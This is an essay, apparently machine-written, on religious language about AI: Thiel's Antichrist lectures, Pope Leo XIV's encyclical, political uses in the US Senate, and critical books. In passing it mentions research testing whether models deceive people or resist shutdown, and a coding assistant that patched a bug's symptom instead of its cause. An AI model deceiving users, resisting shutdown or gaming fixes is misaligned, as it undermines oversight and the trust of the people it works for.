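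The study shows that people on several very different forums describe AI in religious terms. It cannot show how common this is, because the researchers searched for religious phrases and then told a model to extract religious points from the results. This method would probably have found some religion in any set of posts, although the researchers write that the religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions. People also ask friends and newspaper columnists for life advice, so asking an AI for it need not be religious. The study gives examples but no figures for how many users were serious, and several of the most striking examples are jokes. A comparison with posts about another subject, such as climate change or cryptocurrency, would have shown whether AI attracts more of this language.

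Cheres and colleagues also list parallels between AI and religion, such as a prompt resembling a prayer and a model that nobody can explain resembling a mystery of faith. They worry that people who think a chatbot is infallible may follow bad advice, so they want developers to make the systems state that they can be wrong. That recommendation is sensible even without the religious parallels. Their larger conclusion, that new belief systems are developing around AI, needs evidence about what people do over time. Levandowski's church is one real case, but it is small.

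### Does resemblance to religion discredit a warning?

The simplest argument is that a belief is false because it resembles religion. Philosophers call it a genetic fallacy to reject a belief because of its origin. In 2011 the novelist Charlie Stross traced transhumanism back to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture* replied that this history would matter only if modern transhumanists still shared Fedorov's mistakes. One of them, who had little sympathy for transhumanism, still called the argument guilt by association.

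*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that people who expect the Singularity must be fideists, meaning that they believe in it on faith alone, because they can neither deduce it from secure premises nor support it with observations. The objection on LessWrong was that the paper also sets out to refute arguments for the Singularity. A person who relies on a bad argument is mistaken, but is not relying on faith. If the arguments fail, critics can explain why, and calling the belief religious adds nothing to that explanation.

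MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) makes the general case for safety researchers, objecting that an argument from psychology works just as well against a true belief as a false one. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and only their arguments and results show which one can do it. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost money. The same reasoning would have led people to dismiss Norman Borlaug, whose improved wheat helped feed hundreds of millions of people, if he had predicted his own success.

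This reply is correct, but failed predictions are still evidence against new ones. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true so far. Someone who knows nothing about a new prediction except that it belongs on this list should doubt it. MIRI agrees that a belief's odd appearance is some evidence against it, but says this counts for less once a person has heard the arguments. The list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

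A better version of the religious criticism is about how people judge evidence. Cegłowski said that arguments which appeal to religious instincts are hard to dislodge once people accept them. End-time stories are familiar and satisfying, and they give believers an important role, so people may accept weaker evidence for them than they would for a dull claim. This objection gives people who find the warnings convincing a reason to recheck their reasoning, without assuming that the warnings are false.

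The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist sympathetic to research on catastrophic risk, was early in making this argument to the field's researchers. He presented it in a talk, *Avoiding millennialist cognitive biases*, at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) set it out in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. Hughes finds it in many cultures, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism. He thinks it can lead people to overestimate a catastrophic risk, to underestimate one because they expect everything to turn out well, or to become fatalistic. He wanted people to recognise these habits so that they could separate well-founded estimates of risk from the emotions that come with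 them.

If Hughes is right, the problem affects optimists too. A reader who distrusts Yudkowsky because his story resembles the Book of Revelation should distrust Kurzweil at least as much, since Kurzweil also promises eternal life. Tegmark takes roughly this position. He fears unregulated AI, but he says the scientific case for merging with machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

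Nobody has shown that end-time stories make people accept weak evidence about AI. A direct test would give two groups the same facts, one as an end-time story and the other in plain language, and compare how many people were convinced. Neither Cegłowski nor Hughes ran one. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a psychological study which found that people's beliefs about the end of the world predict how they respond to threats such as climate change and AI. This makes the bias more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs or the responses came first, or that anyone accepted weaker evidence. Experiments on whether religious thoughts change people's trust in AI don't test how end-time stories affect the way people judge evidence.

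Some believers have replied less carefully than MIRI. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* insists that the Singularity is atheist because it rests on science, then promises that humans will acquire real powers greater than those people imagined God had. This tends to support Cegłowski, who had said that the idea appeals to committed atheists for this reason. The writer Cory Doctorow was more honest about the difficulty. Introducing an interview with Kurzweil in *Thought Experiments*, he wrote that he couldn't tell whether the Singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

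One useful test is whether believers can say what would change their minds. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski lists five claims and says that giving up any of them would make its author much more sympathetic to him. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Another is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Experience could refute this second claim as companies hand more of their research to AI. MIRI also admits that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem".

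Cegłowski said in 2016 that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was a fair criticism then, but researchers can now test whether models deceive people or resist shutdown, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 provide further evidence. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, called belief in AGI an "eschatological leap of faith", because it assumed that many modest successes would add up to something much grander. That assumption now requires much less faith, because single models have learned to do many kinds of work. These changes do not prove that AI will kill everyone, but they weaken the comparison with religious faith.

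### What religious language does for the speaker

Religious language conveys scale quickly. Most people have no sense of what a superintelligence could do, but they know that demons are dangerous and that summoning one usually ends badly. Musk conveyed in a few words a warning that Bostrom develops over several chapters. But religious language also makes a warning easy to mock, as Marche's review showed. Amodei seems to have seen this problem. In his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he objected to describing practical technological goals in religious terms, although he also predicted the defeat of most diseases.

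Many critics think religious language about AI attracts money. Geraci told AP that the fantasy had not earned much twenty years earlier, whereas Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. Altman does have that incentive, but it doesn't show that religious language persuades investors. Lagerkvist and colleagues go further and write that stories of doom seem to increase investment. They cite CNN's observation that executives warn of extinction while spending heavily on AI. That shows only that the warnings and the spending coincide, and ChatGPT's huge number of users gave investors a simpler reason to invest. The article's other example is Musk's joke that Tesla's Cybertruck offers "the finest in Apocalypse technology", which is not evidence that anyone bought a truck out of fear of AI.

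The organisations that talk most openly about gods and extinction have raised little money by the industry's standards. Levandowski's church had little left when it closed, and MIRI fell far short of its fundraising target in late 2025 despite a recent bestseller. Apocalyptic language may still help a company that has a product to sell, but nobody has measured by how much.

The idea of AI as god, apocalypse or salvation seems to attract followers, mostly by giving them a purpose. Kurzweil told AP that his expectations about technology affect how he thinks about being here and what he does. Cegłowski thought this sense of purpose was dangerous, because someone who believes that trillions of future lives depend on AI research will find it irrational to work on malaria or poverty. MIRI answered that it wanted more people to work on the problem, didn't care who got the credit, and hoped that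 in ten years the work would feel like "normal research".

Scott and Klassen are more concerned that religious language makes the arrival of AI seem inevitable. They call this belief a "genius marketing tool", because people who think a technology is coming whatever they do will argue about how to adapt to it instead of asking who chose to build it. They also think talk of a robot god draws attention away from the companies' power. The suspicion is reasonable, but they do not test whether people who hear such language become more resigned or less interested in regulating companies. People can also worry about both extinction and corporate power. Sanders, for example, used the threat of extinction to justify dissolving companies that break his proposed ban.

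Biblical scholars distinguish prophecy from apocalypse. A prophet's warning is usually conditional. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, its people repent, and the city survives. Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that even a prophet of doom was a reason for hope, because God was still giving people a chance to change. An apocalypse such as the Book of Daniel instead reveals a timetable that God has already fixed. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is closer to Daniel, and a fixed timetable, unlike a conditional warning, gives governments a reason to do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Jonah, since their title begins with "if" and they wrote the book to stop what it describes.

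## Religious arguments about AI in politics

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that warnings like Yudkowsky and Soares's may be more dangerous than the technology. In four lectures in San Francisco that began in September 2025, he argued that fear of catastrophe could bring to power the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before Christ returns. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley have used Christian language against the AI companies. Pope Leo XIV wants governments to create the kind of international institutions that Thiel fears.

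### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and funded JD Vance's Senate campaign. He had discussed the idea for years before the lectures. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes him suggesting at Oxford in 2023 that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon". In a 2024 Hoover Institution interview quoted by AP, he said some modern technology had an apocalyptic dimension and that it would perhaps be strange not to relate it to the Bible.

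A Christian nonprofit called the ACTS 17 Collective hosted Thiel's San Francisco lectures, which were off the record until someone leaked recordings. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the fullest account of the argument. Thiel argues that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each destroy humanity, so frightened people will want an authority strong enough to stop them. Because any country might build these things, the authority would have to cover the whole world. If it became a tyranny, it might last for ever, because nobody could escape it and no rival could defeat it. People would willingly give the Antichrist this power in return for "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, so he would not need to conquer anyone.

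*EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reconstructs the economic part of Thiel's argument. Thiel believes that people in a stagnant economy end up fighting over limited resources, and that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future. On this reading, slowing AI would also be dangerous, and people should accept more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

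Thiel said that the Antichrist today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", rather than the evil scientist that past centuries might have imagined. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel thinks they are naively helping to create treaties and regulators that a future tyrant could use, and does not accuse them of knowingly serving evil.

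Much of this does not depend on the Bible. Bostrom himself suggested in 2019 that some future invention might be so destructive and so easy to make that only worldwide surveillance and government could contain it. He also took the danger of tyranny seriously. Anyone who wants a global ban on superintelligence should be able to say who would enforce it and what would stop the enforcers from abusing their power.

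Thiel moves too quickly from a treaty to a world government. According to Arc Magazine, he said that "one world or not" was "completely the same question" as "antichrist or Armageddon". That leaves out agreements between independent states, which governments have used to limit nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency has sent out inspectors for more than sixty years without becoming a world government. Thiel could answer that AI would need much more intrusive inspections, because computers are far more widespread than uranium. This may be true, but he would still have to show why a body that counts chips would come to control everything else.

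Thiel's examples don't fit well either. Yudkowsky wants an exception for AI that predicts protein shapes, so he does not want to stop all science. Bostrom now recommends moving quickly towards AGI, roughly the opposite of what Thiel accuses him of.

In his third lecture, Thiel extended the argument to tax treaties, sanctions and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. He complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money" and linked this to the mark that people in the Book of Revelation need to buy and sell. These systems have nothing to do with AI risk, and his idea of the Antichrist now covers most of the international rules that a wealthy libertarian might oppose.

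### Girard and Schmitt

Thiel came to know the French thinker René Girard while studying at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they come to want the same things and fight over them. Early societies stopped these fights by uniting against a scapegoat, whose death or expulsion restored peace. In Girard's view, the story of Jesus's crucifixion exposed the practice by showing that the victim was innocent, and scapegoating has worked less well ever since. Rivalry between people with modern weapons could now grow until it destroys them. This explains why Thiel takes Armageddon seriously and distrusts anyone who promises to end all conflict.

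The political part of Peter Thiel's argument about the Antichrist comes mostly from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that a united world would have no enemies left. Arc Magazine traces Thiel's Antichrist to Schmitt's fear of what the theologian Wolfgang Palaver calls "the satanic unification of the world". Schmitt's remedy was the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer", an unnamed power in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds back the "man of lawlessness" until the end. Early Christian writers often took the *katechon* to be the Roman Empire, while Schmitt, according to Arc, saw it in Hitler.

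Thiel thinks the United States could be either the restrainer or the Antichrist. He called it "ground zero of the one-world state" and also of the resistance to it. People can use the idea of a restrainer to excuse a great deal, since almost anything seems better than the end of the world. Thiel praised the Cold War CIA as a "rogue thing" and said people could do "some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

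Thiel found a portrait of the Antichrist in a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a humanitarian and pacifist who wins the world's gratitude before he rules it. In two essays for the religious magazine *First Things*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe updated this figure as a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination. They gave the Catholic theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that a common ethic among religions would bring peace among nations, as a real-life example of the same ambition.

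### What theologians and historians reply

Palaver, a Catholic theologian and expert on Girard, is an awkward source for Thiel. His work introduced Thiel to Schmitt, but Palaver was criticizing Schmitt and warning about the ideas that Thiel took up. Girard's ideas are also hard to combine with Schmitt's. Girard taught that Christians should stop blaming their troubles on a chosen enemy, while Schmitt thought that politics required an enemy. When Thiel tells an audience that a young climate activist serves the Antichrist, he is much closer to Schmitt than to Girard.

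Thiel's use of the Bible is also open to question. The word "antichrist" occurs only in the letters of John, where it means people who deny that Jesus is the Christ, and John says that many have already come. The line about "peace and safety" describes people whom the day of judgement takes by surprise, and it doesn't mention a ruler who promises these things. Thiel also cites Matthew 24:6 to show that the Antichrist will talk about Armageddon all the time, but in that verse Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars and should not be alarmed. Christians have combined such passages into a single story for centuries, but that story is an interpretation and cannot settle a question about AI policy.

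Damian Thompson, a former editor of the *Catholic Herald* who wrote his doctorate on apocalyptic belief, replied that the Antichrist had mostly troubled "frightened peasants or credulous fundamentalists" until Silicon Valley revived him (The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*). American history supports his scepticism. Fundamentalists in the 1930s also worried about a growing state, and the historian Matthew Avery Sutton has described how they saw signs of the Antichrist in Mussolini and in Roosevelt's New Deal, which did not lead to a world government.

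Lichtenberg objects that Peter Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* adds that Palantir has helped American immigration officers to profile migrants and the Israeli army to choose targets. Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that a tyrant who wanted to watch everybody would find such software useful. None of this proves that Thiel is insincere, and Lichtenberg accepts that he has studied these writers seriously. The better objection is that the theory ends discussion, because a company can bargain with a regulator over an audit but would not bargain with someone it considered a servant of the Antichrist.

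### Did Thiel's theory reach the government?

Thiel has better access to the American government than almost any other writer on AI. He has links to Vance, and he once employed Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser. In September 2025, while Thiel was giving his lectures, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

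That is Thiel's conclusion, but Kratsios did not use his religious argument, and American conservatives opposed global regulators long before the lectures. Business interests and rivalry with China are enough to explain the policy. No known bill, order or official speech cites the Antichrist theory, so the evidence that it influenced policy is weak. The evidence that Thiel's money and friendships had influence is much stronger, but they would matter whatever he believed about the end of the world.

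Thiel has doubts even about Vance. He complained in the lectures that the Vice-President, a Catholic convert, was "too close to the Pope". He worries about "caesaropapist fusion", the union of political and religious authority, and hoped Vance and the Pope would quarrel more.

### Bannon, Allen and Hawley

Others on the American right think that the builders of AI have a dangerous religion. Joe Allen, who studied religion at university, covers the subject for *War Room*, Bannon's daily programme. In *Dark Aeon* (2023), which has a foreword by Bannon, Allen presents transhumanism as a rival faith in which machines replace God and engineers promise eternal life. Robert Geraci had described much the same pattern in his scholarship, but Allen treats it as an attack, which he calls a "war against humanity" in the book's subtitle.

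On the air, Bannon often uses secular arguments. He has complained that a nail salon in Washington faces more regulation than the makers of AI, and he talks about lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. He also accepts allies who do not share his faith. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky, an atheist, co-wrote.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and an evangelical Christian, made the fullest political version of the argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He said that the AI revolution was proceeding on transhumanist lines and working against the ordinary worker, whose dignity he regards as a Christian idea. His bills use different language. That July he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent, a measure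 that senators could support without sharing his concerns about transhumanism.

Evangelical leaders also wrote to Trump directly, in a letter that the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez organised in May 2025. They welcomed AI that cures diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. They also wanted religious leaders to advise the government. Moore and Rodriguez had both worked with Trump before, so they could expect him to see the letter. But his policy of building AI as quickly as possible did not change in the following months.

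### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Companies wanted the ban because they feared having to follow fifty sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists, then abandoned it on 30 June. Early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

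Bannon's programme, *War Room*, probably added to the pressure on Blackburn to give up the compromise, though other people were pressing her too. The conservative lawyer Mike Davis used the programme to campaign against the ban, and its listeners are the kind of voters Republican senators fear in primaries. Blackburn gave up the compromise during that campaign.

The evidence for a religious cause is weak. Blackburn said the ban could let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. Her state, which includes Nashville, had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from copying singers' voices. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had also objected, mainly because they wanted to keep their powers. Hawley opposed the ban, but he gave his speech on transhumanism two months after the vote. Moore and Rodriguez had written to the president rather than to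 Congress. The Catholic bishops had written to Congress in June, but USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* describes ethical principles and recommendations on a wide range of policies. Catholic News Agency's *Bishops to Congress* (2025) presents the letter as an appeal for human dignity and the common good.

The size of the majority is also misleading, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the ban had no reason to defend it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Bannon's side had won in Congress but could not stop Trump from pursuing the ban's aim in another way. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

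### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on 25 May 2026. He had signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the conditions of industrial workers (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*). Signing it on that date implicitly compares AI to the factory system. In that comparison, the main questions are who owns AI, who does the work and what the state owes to the weak, whereas a comparison with the atomic bomb would have focused on rival armies.

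The argument starts from the Catholic belief that every person has dignity because God made people in his image. That dignity does not depend on intelligence, so a machine cleverer than a person does not lower anyone's worth. Leo writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. He concludes that they cannot take over moral decisions. "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation," he writes, so nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to an artificial system. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*, quotes both passages.

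Leo's objection would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, because it concerns who answers for the killing. A soldier who shoots a child can feel guilt and stand trial, which a machine cannot do. The objection is weaker for other irreversible decisions. If a medical AI is clearly more accurate than any doctor, requiring a doctor to decide could lead to more deaths, and an appeal to dignity is not enough to settle how to weigh them.

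Leo also urges lawmakers to create regulatory tools that can uphold justice, and he wants the people affected by AI to have a say in its oversight. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, by the security analyst Benjamin Jensen, highlights his warnings about a "culture of power" and "new forms of slavery", which include dangerous and illegal work in the mines that supply the AI industry.

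### The address to AI scientists

On 30 October 2026 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, brought AI researchers from many countries to meet the pope. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told them that the future of AI is not fixed and that people can guide the technology, change it and, when necessary, reject some of its uses. He said a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

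He then said that giving AI systems rights or legal personality risked obscuring human responsibility and leaving injured people to confront "a faceless entity". Companies are already legal persons, and their victims can sue them because they have money and directors. An AI system with legal personality might have neither. Someone it harmed could win in court and collect nothing, while the company that built it kept the profits. A legislature could avoid this by requiring insurance, so the argument does not rule out every form of legal personality, but anyone who proposes one needs to explain who would pay.

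Leo reaches the same conclusion as Harari by a different argument. Harari fears that AI will manipulate people into granting it rights, whereas Leo fears that people will use AI's rights to escape blame. Leo's fear seems more immediate, because companies have an obvious interest in limiting their liability and can pursue it without AI deceiving anyone.

The pope's third point was that some decisions must always stay under effective human control. He mentioned lists of suspects and border databases, which can reduce a person to a piece of data. He repeated the encyclical's demand that AI be "disarmed", and urged the governments due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November they agreed to start drafting international rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, so the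 pope deserves little credit for the agreement, which fell short of what he had asked for.

Leo also said that the benefits of AI should reach those who need them most. He ended with institutions, the subject of the Associated Press headline *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He said that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He wanted common standards, independent supervision and clear ways to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm. He did not say how to persuade rivals like the United States and China to accept international institutions, the problem that defeated the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.

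This is close to what Thiel fears, and Lichtenberg cites reports that Thiel now regards Leo as an unwitting helper of the Antichrist. In an August address published by the Holy See (2026), Leo told a network of Catholic politicians that their task "is not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". This moderation doesn't answer Thiel's charge, because Thiel's Antichrist is supposed to sound reasonable. But if both extreme and moderate regulators count as signs of the same evil, Thiel's theory gives no way to distinguish good regulators from bad ones.

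### Who in government has cited the pope

Vance responded within a day. The AFP report *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* says he also called the letter a necessary act of moral leadership. Two days later he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that he wanted to "endorse" the pope's concern about war, and that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Daily Citizen, published by the evangelical group Focus on the Family, relayed the message to its largely non-Catholic readers in *VP JD Vance*.

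Vance, the serving vice-president, named the pope and repeated a specific claim from his letter, which is stronger documented evidence of influence than there is for Harari or Thiel. It is much less clear that this changed anything. American military policy had required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The American government also continued to resist a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Vance was already sympathetic, having told Douthat a year earlier that he looked to the Church for moral leadership on AI. He also had a political reason to praise the pope, because the pope and the White House had been quarrelling over the war with Iran.

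Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, told Scanlon she was glad that the pope had called for protecting children from AI. She then used his call to support her own earlier work by praising the Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed a year before the encyclical. The law makes websites remove sexual images shared without consent.

Catholic organisations promoted the encyclical in Congress. On 2 June the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about its policy proposals (Desciak (2026), in *Jesuits to Congress*). Chris Kellerman, who wrote the letter, told America Magazine that he wanted people to be able to find the proposals without "reading the whole thing". Boston College's *Congressional briefing on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* describes how three theologians explained the encyclical at the Capitol on 17 June. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails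 Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reported that it was entering discussions of child safety and labour rules in Congress and state legislatures. Her evidence came from Catholic policy experts, who probably want the encyclical to have influence. By September, Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman had also endorsed it (McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

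*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter devoted to the pope, makes the boldest claim. It points out that only days after the encyclical appeared, Trump signed an AI order he had shelved. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring, which may also explain the order, and nobody has produced a memo or a witness connecting the order with the pope. No known bill credits the encyclical. There is strong evidence that the encyclical reached American politicians, but only weak evidence that it changed a law or an order.

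People with opposite views of AI risk have also claimed the pope as an ally. Jensen praises him for ignoring "theoretical" extinction and complains that Congress has held countless hearings on it. A few weeks before the encyclical, Bernie Sanders had complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the subject. Max Tegmark, who fears losing control of AI, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*). Gary Marcus attended the October meeting and endorsed all five of Leo's points. His *Report from the Vatican* (2026) calls Leo the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders. Marcus had called for a global AI agency in 2023, so he already believed some of what Leo said.

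### Religious reasons and religious images

Leo also uses images, but his argument depends on them less than Thiel's does. His language about AI laying down its arms is figurative, and his encyclical compares the pride of the industry to the Tower of Babel. Someone who has never heard of Babel can still follow Leo's argument about responsibility, dispute a step in it or propose compulsory insurance as an answer. Without the Antichrist, Thiel still has a serious argument about tyranny, but he loses his grounds for treating Yudkowsky and Thunberg as agents of evil.

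Hawley and Allen fall between them. The belief that every worker has dignity is a reason to ask who will lose a job to AI, and it can guide a law. Calling AI executives transhumanists is a claim about their motives that is true of some of them, but it does not help a senator decide whether a particular state law is sensible.

Reasoned religious ethics has drawbacks too, because it depends on premises that many voters don't share. Leo asserts that machines experience nothing, for example, which some philosophers dispute. This kind of argument also spreads less easily. Reporters repeated the word "Antichrist" for months, but few explained subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them.

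### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders

Leaders of other religions have mostly entered AI politics through a Vatican project. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its principles include transparency, impartiality and human responsibility. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim body, signed it in January 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and Shinto leaders signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024.

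Italy's signature makes this a documented but minor political use. Italy took on no legal duty by signing, and the European Commission was already preparing the AI Act. No known law cites the Jewish, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist signatories. The text is so general that people of very different faiths could agree on it, and Microsoft and IBM could sign it without giving up a product.

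## Books that see hype and company power as the main danger

Pope Leo's encyclical pleased some secular critics of the AI industry. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, was relieved that an institution had at last recognised AI as a tool for consolidating power. Five popular books make versions of the same case. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe much of AI as oversold. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call it a con in *The AI Con* (2025), and the journalist Karen Hao compares its makers to colonial powers in *Empire of AI* (2025). Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) and Gil Duran's *The Nerd Reich* (2026) are mainly about what the industry's billionaires believe. These writers disagree about how well AI works, and its improvement has weakened some of their arguments more than others.

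### AI as snake oil

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Kapoor, then his doctoral student. The book opens with an imagined world that has only one word, "vehicle", for bicycles, buses and spacecraft, and where people argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment. They think arguments about AI are often confused in the same way, because the term covers technologies that have little in common, such as chatbots and programs that score job applicants.

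They mainly criticize predictive AI, software that forecasts what will happen to a person to inform decisions about bail, jobs or medical care. In one test they discuss, 160 research teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and family evictions from thousands of facts about each family. The best models were barely more accurate than a simple formula that used four facts. Hundreds of American hospitals had bought a program to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

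An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad decision. One program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. That was true, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care, and some could have died.

In this view, the harms are wrongful refusals of bail, work or treatment. Most of the remedies are ordinary, such as requiring proof that a product works before a government buys it and enforcing the laws against fraud and discrimination. This part of the book has aged well because more advanced models still lack the information that some predictions require. Whether a family is evicted, for example, may depend on a landlord's decision next year to sell the house.

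### AI as a con

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot". Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they argue that chatbots depend on a "parlor trick". People understand language by automatically guessing what the speaker meant. When a chatbot produces fluent text, readers imagine a mind behind it and credit the machine with thoughts they supplied themselves.

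Bender and Hanna argue that employers and governments use this illusion as an excuse to cut costs. Hollywood writers, who went on strike for 148 days in 2023, feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and pay a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. Bender and Hanna expect the same in public services, with poor people getting chatbots while the powerful keep their doctors and lawyers. They point out that Google's head of health AI said he would not want the company's medical model involved in his own family's care.

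Their slogan is that AI won't take your job but will make it worse, though they also say that AI has cut careers short and that companies rehire workers at a fraction of their old pay. They recommend union contracts, regulation, refusing to use AI, and ridicule. Bender told the editor of Tech Policy Press that laws protecting the right to organise are an important kind of AI regulation (Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*). A reviewer for the legal research site LLRX thought that mocking names like "mathy maths" spoiled a serious argument.

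The claim about the parlor trick has fared worst. Bender repeated it in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), which suggests that testers who see "reasoning" are misreading a system that only models which words are likely to come next. That could explain why a chatbot's essay impresses people, but it can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, completed the proof in November 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Bender can still say that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what Claude did, but the proof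 would still be correct.

Other claims about what AI cannot do have failed too. Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* quotes its claim that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality" and mentions the book's example of robotaxis that need help from remote drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not AI boosters, now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Bender and Hanna also disputed that AI could speed up science. The design magazine Eye quotes their complaint that boosters think science is "only about ideas, rather than communities of practice". Science does need communities, and mathematicians did have to check what the Lean proof proved, but the proof answered a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years.

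Their evidence about work is also out of date. In the interview with Hendrix, Hanna described a May 2025 story about a coding assistant that had patched the symptom of a bug instead of its cause. She also described a Danish survey of 25,000 workers that found little gain in productivity from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

The argument about who benefits from AI holds even if AI works well. A studio has more reason to replace its writers if the chatbot writes well. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026), who write from within the critical tradition, think critics should stop disputing whether language models work and ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Calling AI a fake may also have a political downside. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the left has refused to engage with the technology and so has left the debate to the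 right, though Bernie Sanders has since become an obvious exception.

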